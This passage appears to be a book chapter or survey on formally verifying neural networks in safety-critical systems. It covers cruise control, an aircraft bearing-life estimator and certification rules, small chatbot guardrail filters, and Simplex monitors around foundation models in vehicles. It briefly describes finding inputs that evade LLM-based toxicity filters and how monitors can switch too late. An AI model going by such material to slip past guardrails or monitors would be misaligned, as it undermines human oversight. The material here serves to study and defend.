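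| After retraining the controller | repeat the whole analysis | repeat only the network query | check the certificate again, perhaps retrain it |

Reachability suits manoeuvres that end, such as a landing or a lane change, and does not require knowing why the system is safe. For a car that may drive for hours, an envelope is the best choice if someone can derive one, because the argument is readable and still holds each time the network is retrained. A certificate is worth trying when no formula is known and the system has few dimensions.

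All three kinds of proof depend on equations that someone wrote down. In the cruise-control example, a wet road might halve the maximum braking from 8 to 4 m/s², which doubles the braking distance at a closing speed of 20 m/s from 25 to 50 metres. The network would still obey the envelope for a dry road, and the car would crash. An engineer can see this assumption in the formula and set B for the worst road the car will meet, which leaves larger gaps in good weather. In a learned certificate, the braking limit is implicit in the network that represents the motion, so changing it means training and verifying again.

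The envelope also relies on an exact measurement of the gap. If the distance sensor reads 28 metres when the true gap is 26, holding speed will appear safe when it is not. The derivation can allow for this by subtracting the largest sensor error from p, if that error is known.

An envelope can also protect a car whose network is unverified. A small program checks the same inequality before each command and brakes fully if the command would violate it. This needs no neural network verifier and works for networks of any size, but a poorly trained network would trigger emergency braking in traffic, endangering the car behind. Verifying the network beforehand shows where this braking could happen. For the retrained cruise-control network, it could happen only at gaps below 0.08.

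## A component-life estimator and aviation certification

Airlines replace many aircraft parts on a fixed schedule, whether or not they are worn. Collins Aerospace, an American maker of aircraft equipment, has trained neural networks that estimate how much longer a part such as a bearing will last, so that mechanics can replace it only when necessary. The estimate goes to maintenance planners, so a mistake doesn't change the network's next input within a tenth of a second, the way it does in cruise control. But an estimate that is too long can leave a worn bearing in an aircraft.

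*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) turned the problem into a test for verifiers, and VNN-COMP still uses it. The three networks are convolutional ReLU networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Each takes 400 to 800 inputs, which are sensor readings from successive moments, and returns a single number, the component's remaining life.

### Three kinds of specification

Sensors are never exact, and a maintenance decision shouldn't depend on their noise. Suppose the network estimates 200 hours for one set of readings. A robustness specification might require the estimate to stay between 190 and 210 hours if four of those readings change by up to 5%. This is local robustness again, but for a quantity instead of a class. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark changes between 2 and 16 inputs, by 5% to 40%.

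Monotonicity reflects the fact that bearings don't repair themselves. If the readings indicate more wear, the estimate must not rise:

x shows at least as much wear as x₀ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x₀)

For example, if the vibration readings increase by 10%, the estimate must be at most 200 hours. The benchmark uses shifts of 5% to 20%. The requirement makes sense only for readings that rise with wear. If the edges of a crack wear smooth and vibration falls for a while, a longer estimate would satisfy the specification even though the bearing is getting worse.

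"If-then" specifications require the output to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. An engineer who knows how bearings fail might require the estimate to be below 50 hours whenever every vibration reading is in the top tenth of its range. This checks whether the network does its intended job, which the other two kinds of specification can't establish. A network that returned 100 hours for every bearing would be perfectly robust and never violate monotonicity, but it would fail this specification.

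### What proofs at sampled points cover

The robustness and monotonicity specifications are local. A script picks points at random from the test data and generates a specification around each one. If-then specifications don't depend on sampled points, so a proof of one covers every input in the stated ranges.

A made-up estimator with one wear reading c, between 0 and 10, shows what local proofs can miss:

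y = 100 − 8c + 12 · max(0, c − 9)

The estimate falls to 28 hours at c = 9, then rises to 32 hours at c = 10. At the sampled point c = 8, the estimate is 36 hours. With upward shifts of up to 20% allowed, every reading from 8 to 9.6 gives at most 36 hours, so the local specification holds. It compares each shifted reading only with the sampled point, not with other shifted readings. A sample at 9.5 would have exposed the fault, but test data may contain few bearings that are nearly worn out. A global query with two copies of the network, which VNN-LIB 2.0 allows, would find the pair 9 and 10.

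With 400 inputs, the gaps are much larger. A robustness proof that lets 16 readings vary fixes the other 384 at their sampled values, and there are about 10²⁸ ways to choose the 16. Any finite number of these proofs covers zero volume of the input space. The proofs may also miss ordinary faults. If the 400 inputs were 20 readings from each of 20 sensors, one badly calibrated sensor would shift 20 inputs at once, which is more than the 16 that each proof lets vary.

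In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced each global requirement with a representative set of local properties at the test points, because existing tools could handle local properties. Their method combines abstract interpretation, which bounds the output over a whole set of inputs, with simulations that search for counterexamples. They did not assess how closely the local properties approximate the global one and left that for future work.

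### Why the usual evidence doesn't fit

Before a regulator approves aircraft software, its developers must trace every function to a written requirement and test it. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explains why neither tracing nor coverage helps much with a neural network. Full coverage is too easy to achieve, because a network performs nearly the same operations for every input, and it doesn't reveal unintended behaviour. Tracing fails because no single weight or neuron corresponds to a requirement.

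Formal verification can help fill this gap. Cofer describes a Marabou analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis showed that the network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder (less than 2,750 metres away) flying in the same direction, but did not turn it away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Engineers could then correct this fault, which no coverage figure would have shown.

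The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has had a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, since 2011. But regulators lack an agreed way to apply these methods to software learned from data.

### The report by EASA and Collins

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins studied this question in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023. "Learning assurance" is EASA's term for evidence that the data and the training process have produced a model fit for its purpose. According to EASA, the project found that formal methods can provide evidence for certification objectives concerning a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour.

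In Cofer's account of the draft industry standard, stability concerns small changes around the training data, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the conditions for which engineers designed the system. By these definitions, the benchmark's robustness specifications provide evidence of stability, but little evidence about how the estimator handles a bearing in unusual heat unless the test data include one.

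The project demonstrated the methods on the bearing estimator, which is used for maintenance on the ground. It used formal and statistical techniques to check data quality and the network's properties. The report doesn't recommend a particular tool. In its summary, EASA identifies scalability and applicability as the main obstacles, especially for models with many inputs. This was before the 2026 competition, in which the best verifiers handled thousands of inputs, though only for very small changes to them.

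ForMuLA did not make proofs an accepted route to approval. Cofer calls formal methods an "anticipated" means of compliance (a way to show that a product meets a requirement). Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) make the stronger claim that certification guidance advocates formal methods for managing the learning process and verifying the finished model.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA's main guidance on machine learning is its AI Concept Paper. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that act under human oversight (Level 2). The bearing estimator would belong to Level 1. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 3, which adds more advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). The addition of symbolic AI matters for neuro-symbolic systems because the earlier guidance concentrated on models that learn from data.

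Binding rules are further behind. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act (NPA 2025-07). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA was still moving towards such requirements in September 2026.

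In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) sets out the evidence it expects. Developers should define what the system is for and the conditions in which it will work, control data quality, verify the model, test its robustness and monitor it in service. The paper mentions robustness testing but not formal proof. EASA also expects less evidence where people rely less on the system. A tool like the bearing estimator might need no qualification of its own if mechanics independently checked every estimate, but it would need qualification if they relied on the estimates in safety-related work.

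Werner (2026) points out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. A company can therefore offer a proof as evidence, but must persuade the regulator that the proof meets the objective.

The industry standard may eventually provide more detail. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked together on machine learning since 2019. Their joint standard is called both ED-324 and ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. As of late 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. Supporting information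 and use cases should follow in mid-2027.

According to the 2025 slides, the first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation assigns each function an assurance level based on the harm a failure could cause, from A for catastrophic down to E for none. The draft excludes functions at levels A and B, for which a proof would be worth the most effort. Cofer had argued in 2023 that small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs could qualify even for level A, with formal methods as one way to rule out unintended behaviour.

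Cofer's outline of an earlier draft also separates the trained model from the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft. Developers first check the trained model for generalisation, stability and robustness, then show that the implementation preserves those properties. A proof about the trained model alone would not satisfy the second step.

As of December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have based an approval on a proof about a neural network. The bearing estimator was a research demonstration.

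### A proved property in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about safety. It divides the claim into smaller ones until a test, proof, calculation or working procedure can support each one. The PHM Society (2010) presents verification as a source of evidence for a certification case.

Suppose an airline wants to claim that no monitored bearing wears out in flight. Its case might rest on four premises, with invented figures:

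| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| With exact readings, the estimate is at most 30 hours too long | Tests on bearings run until they fail |
| Sensor readings are accurate to within 5% | Calibration records |
| Errors of up to 5% change the estimate by at most 10 hours | Robustness proof |
| Mechanics read the estimate every 10 flying hours and replace the bearing if it is below 60 | Maintenance procedures and records |

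The first three premises imply that the estimate is at most 40 hours too long. If the estimate is 60 hours or more, the bearing has at least 20 hours left and will still have at least 10 at the next reading. So the bearing never fails between readings, provided it had at least 10 hours left at the first reading.

The proof supports only one premise, and the rest of the argument depends on other kinds of evidence. If the tests missed a type of damage for which the estimate is 60 hours too long, a bearing could fail even though the proof is correct. The airline also needs a reason to trust the verifier, such as a proof certificate.

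A global monotonicity proof could strengthen the first premise. If a test showed an estimate of 36 hours for one bearing, the proof would guarantee that no readings with more wear give a longer estimate. Each test would therefore put an upper limit on the estimates for many untested bearings. A local proof extends the test result only to readings within the permitted shifts.

The third premise has a gap, because the proofs concern sampled readings and the airline needs the property to hold for its own aircraft's readings. New readings would almost never fall inside a set the verifier has already covered, because those sets fix 384 inputs at sampled values. The airline could instead run the verifier on each new set of readings, letting all 400 inputs vary by up to 5%. Maintenance planning happens on the ground, so a wait of a few minutes is acceptable. If the verifier found a counterexample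 or ran out of time, a mechanic would inspect the bearing. This would close the gap, but if the verifier's bounds were often too loose, mechanics would be back to inspecting most bearings by hand.

The assurance case for a system that acts in flight needs a fallback that works immediately, because the system can't wait for a mechanic. In a demonstration that Cofer describes, a monitor predicts where the aircraft and the intruder will fly and can switch from the neural network's avoidance plan to a backup plan. NASA (2024) proposes system-level arguments built from contracts for the learned component, its environment, the monitors and the fallback plans. Here, a proof about the network can reduce how often the backup takes over, but the safety claim depends mainly on whether the monitor reacts in time and whether the backup plan is safe from the position where it takes control.

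## Systems that contain foundation models

Developers now build language models and vision-language models into cars, drones and robots to interpret scenes and suggest plans. These are foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then reuse for many tasks. They can have billions of parameters, compared with at most 262,000 in the bearing estimator, and are far too large for today's verifiers. They also lack a specification, since nobody can write "a harmless answer" or "a sensible manoeuvre" as a condition on numbers. Engineers can still verify small networks that filter the model's inputs, the ordinary software between the model and the controls, and fragments of the model itself.

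### How far proofs reach into language models

A language model turns a prompt into vectors, passes them through a stack of similar blocks and scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It adds one token to the text and repeats the process. Local robustness for a single step means that small changes to the input vectors don't change the token with the highest score.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checking this property on the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 12 blocks and 124 million parameters. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. These certificates aren't strict proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. A factor of 1.5 would have certified 54%, but a factor of 2 was needed to eliminate wrong certificates in tests on 150 samples from GPT-2 and a smaller model.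 Finding no errors in 150 samples is still consistent with a true error rate of 2% at 95% confidence.

A strict proof of this property would still cover little. Replacing one word with another usually changes the vectors by much more than 0.002, and an answer consists of many tokens, each of which affects the next.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to language models. CORA's method is sound, but its zonotopes may be too loose to prove a property that holds.

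Other work narrows the model or the claim:

- Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, used the equivalence in their title to verify robustness even when a change makes the text longer or shorter. Earlier methods for transformers mostly handled word substitutions.
- *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a language model by a machine with finitely many states and derives guarantees for a restricted architecture.
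- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check small circuits inside a model, for example whether a circuit makes the same decision as a short program on every input in a stated domain.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of rare unsafe outputs rather than proving safety for every input. The simplest such bound needs only samples. If 3,000 independent answers include no unsafe one, the probability of an unsafe answer is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a million answers a day, that still allows up to 1,000 unsafe ones. The bound also assumes that future prompts resemble the sampled ones, but an attacker picks prompts that make failure likely.

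### A filter small enough to verify

Several proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. A developer can put a small filter in front of the language model to recognise such questions and trigger a fixed answer. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) studies how to verify a filter for these questions and another for medical questions. The competition benchmark safeNLP uses the same kind of networks and box-shaped input regions.

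Before the filter runs, a much larger network, Sentence-BERT, turns the sentence into an embedding, a vector that should be close to those of sentences with similar meanings. The filter takes 30 numbers as input rather than text. With 128 hidden units and two outputs, it has only about 4,200 parameters.

To define a set of inputs, the team altered each sentence in several ways, such as adding typos or dropping words, and drew a box around the embeddings of all the versions. For example, the box for "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" encloses the embeddings of that sentence and six altered versions. A proof then shows that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

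But another paraphrase can easily fall outside the box. Suppose an eighth sentence comes from the same source as the other seven. On any one coordinate, it has a 2 in 8 chance of being the smallest or largest of the eight, which would put it outside. If the 30 coordinates were independent, its chance of falling inside the box would be 0.75³⁰, or about 1 in 5,600. With 100 sentences instead of seven, the chance would be about 55%.

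Real coordinates aren't independent, and a sentence that misses its own box may land in a neighbouring one, so the measured figures are better. The "inside" columns show how many newly generated rewordings fell in any of the sets:

| Sets of embeddings | Identity questions: proved | Inside | Medical questions: proved | Inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ±0.005 around each sentence | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
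| Cubes, ±0.05 | 1.8% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around altered versions | 11.7% | 47.7% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| The same boxes, after adversarial training in them | 45.1% | 47.7% | 82.2% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes have the best proof rate, but 3,400 of them contain only 2,821 of the 144,500 rewordings. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". They propose boxes shaped to follow the altered sentences, which improve both the proof rate and the number of rewordings contained.

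The "inside" figures count all boxes, including those without a proof. If the rewordings were evenly spread over the boxes, the proofs in the last row would cover between a fifth and a quarter of the rewordings. Coverage would probably be lower for real users' wording, because the test rewordings include the same kinds of alteration used to shape the boxes.

A box can also contain a sentence with a different meaning. When the team asked a language model to rephrase a user's question about chatting to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which isn't a question about the chatbot's identity. If its embedding lies in a verified box, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it.

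Most of the safeNLP properties in the 2026 competition were false, but each counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof that a property holds doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, the model that maps each sentence to a vector.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried a similar approach on larger filters for toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They verified only the last layer, which computes a weighted sum of the model's final vector. For a box with lower limits lᵢ and upper limits uᵢ, the lowest possible sum is

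Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ are the weights and b is a constant. This calculation is exact and takes almost no time, however large the rest of the model is. The team drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts, and in every configuration they found a point that the filter classifies as harmless.

Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three filters have safety holes, but two problems weaken their evidence. As with the truck pictures, the corner of a box may not correspond to any real input, and they can't turn their counterexamples back into text. The boxes also leave out many of the texts they should cover. For Llama, a single box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of new toxic texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered most toxic messages.

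### Keeping the model away from the controls

Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers should not have to verify a whole foundation model to use it safely. In their proposal from October 2026, the model interprets images and suggests plans but never controls the vehicle directly. Its output goes into a symbolic world model, an explicit record of objects, positions, relations and times. Rules, planners and monitors use this record instead of pixels.

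Each component has a contract that states its operating assumptions and what it must deliver. For example, a perception component's contract might require it to report distances to within 2 metres, assuming daylight and a clean lens. Engineers could derive the error limit from recorded drives, as in the conformal method for camera-guided vehicles.

The proofs then concentrate on questions with exact answers, such as whether each component's output satisfies the next component's assumptions and whether format conversions preserve units, coordinates and uncertainty. If developers replace the foundation model, they can keep the proofs about the other components as long as the new model meets the old contract.

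The proposal also uses foundation models before deployment to draft specifications, monitors and proofs. A separate tool checks each draft and returns errors to the model for another attempt, so nobody has to trust the model itself. This works less well for specifications, because a checker can establish that a formula is consistent but not that it captures the traffic law it came from. For example, a draft could omit the law's exception for emergency vehicles and still pass every formal check.

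### One driving decision

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and someone is standing at a crossing 31 metres ahead. A vision-language model reports the pedestrian and proposes holding speed because the person seems to be waiting. Under a design like the one Zheng and colleagues propose, the evidence for each step would look like this:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the pedestrian | Tested on labelled pictures |
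| A laser scanner measures the distance to within 2 m | Tested, and assumed to hold today |
| A program enters the pedestrian and the distance in the world model | Proved to preserve units and coordinates |
| A rule treats the crossing as occupied | Proved that the program follows the rule; assumed that the rule is right |
| The model proposes holding speed | None needed |
| A monitor checks that the car can still stop | Proved for the stated delays and braking |
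| The brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s² | Tested, and assumed for this road surface |

The design makes the model's proposal harmless, but safety still depends on the model's perception. If the model fails to detect the pedestrian, the world model contains no pedestrian, and the car drives on without violating any proved property. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that later reasoning can be formally correct about a world model that is wrong. A monitor could reduce the risk by using the scanner directly and treating any object near the road as a possible pedestrian, but the car would then brake unnecessarily more often.

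### Switching in time

The monitor and brakes in this example form a Simplex architecture. A capable but unverified controller normally drives, a monitor watches the state of the vehicle, and a simple verified controller takes over when necessary. The verified controller doesn't have to do the same job as the unverified one. It may just brake a car or make a drone hover.

The program that guarded the cruise-control car worked like this, but it assumed exact measurements and brakes that respond at once. A realistic monitor has to allow for both. Let d be the measured distance, e the largest measurement error, v the speed, A the strongest acceleration the model can command and B the guaranteed braking. Let t be the time from the measurement until the brakes take hold if the monitor waits for its next check before switching. The model may keep control only if

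d − e > vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B)

The first two terms on the right add up to the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the last term is its braking distance. The condition is for the worst case, in which the model accelerates the car as hard as it can until the brakes engage.

In one example, e = 2 m, A = 2 m/s² and B = 6 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, so t = 0.4 seconds. The right-hand side is 6 + 0.16 + 20.8 = 26.96 metres, so the measured distance must be above 28.96 metres for the model to keep control. It does so at 31 metres and, 0.1 seconds later, at 29.5 metres. The monitor switches to braking at the next check, when the measured distance is 28 metres. Even if the true distance is only 26 metres, the car covers 4.5 metres before the brakes take hold and 18.75 metres while braking, and stops 2.75 metres short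 of the pedestrian.

If the monitor had to wait 0.6 seconds for a vision-language model to describe each scene, t would be 1 second and the limit would rise to 42.1 metres. A monitor that did not account for this delay would switch too late. Greater uncertainty also raises the limit. If fog increased the measurement error from 2 to 8 metres, the limit would be 35 metres instead of 29.

For vehicles with more complicated motion, a tool can compute all the states the vehicle could reach before a later switch takes effect. Zheng and colleagues cite this computation, called real-time reachability, as a basis for switching, but it has to finish before the next check. They also point out that a monitor can't observe everything that matters. In the example, the tyres' grip is uncertain until the car brakes.

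A shield is a milder protection that blocks or changes individual actions but leaves the model in control. At 28 metres, the car can no longer accelerate safely, but holding its speed until the next check requires only 6 + 18.75 + 2 = 26.75 metres. A shield would therefore block acceleration and let the car continue at 15 m/s. At the next check, the distance is 26.5 metres, so the car has to brake.

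### Outputs that cannot break a rule

Developers can build a rule into the network's output instead of checking each action afterwards. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of assurances, from checks after training to requirements that are part of the architecture. One option is a layer that assigns zero probability to every forbidden combination of outputs.

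In the earlier traffic example, the networks gave probabilities of 0.7 for brake, 0.3 for accelerate, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, and the combinations that satisfy the rule had a total probability of 0.724. The layer removes all other combinations and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.724. The probability of braking rises to 0.7/0.724 = 0.967. The probability of accelerating falls to 0.024/0.724 = 0.033, all of it for the case with neither a red light nor a car. The layer enforces the rule for every possible picture without a verifier having to analyse the networks, so their size doesn't matter.

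The rule still concerns only the network's outputs, not the road. In the example where both networks missed the red light, they gave 0.95 for accelerate and 0.05 for each of the other three outputs. The layer would leave the probability of accelerating at about 94%.

A similar technique works for language models. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that could not lead to text with the required grammar. An engineer could use this to restrict a planner to a fixed list of commands. But "accelerate" is a valid command whether or not someone is on the crossing, so the car still needs a shield that checks the distance.

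### Can a world model support a guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues for a similar approach to advanced AI in general, beyond narrow goals such as stopping before a crossing. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The result would be a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The antibiotic dispenser described earlier already has all three parts, though for one drug and one concentration limit.

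Critics such as Andrew Dickson (2024) reply that nobody can make the world model accurate enough. Pharmacologists have a usable equation for how a drug leaves the blood, but no comparable equation predicts what a chatbot's advice will lead a million users to do. Even a flawless proof could offer no protection if it is based on a poor model of their behaviour.

One answer is that a guarantee needs reliable limits rather than an accurate prediction. The stopping condition requires only that the brakes can slow the car by at least 6 m/s². However, limits wide enough to be safe can make a system useless. Suppose the world model allows any pedestrian to step into the road 5 metres ahead of the car. With the same brakes and delays and no measurement error, the car can stop in time only below about 21 km/h, so it would have to drive that slowly past every busy pavement. A model that assigned a probability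 to such a step would permit higher speeds, but the guarantee would then depend on data about how pedestrians behave, which could change.

Developments since 2024 have helped most with the verifier. AI agents can now write verification tools, such as Vibecheck and Philipp's proof checkers. Chiatti and colleagues cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical proofs and checks them with the theorem prover Lean. If proofs become easy to produce, the labour of writing them will no longer be a strong objection to Dalrymple and colleagues' plan. Dickson's objection remains, because a better prover doesn't reveal how slippery a road is or what a pedestrian will do.

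Zheng and colleagues partly agree with both sides. They want explicit world models and machine-checked proofs, but they treat the match between the world model and reality as an unsolved research problem. Where nobody can prove that match, they rely on tests and on monitors that detect when an assumption fails. They call verifying unrestricted general-purpose models "a valuable grand challenge" and recommend starting with small guardrail models and with code or mathematics that has an exact definition of correctness, then moving to planners for a single domain.
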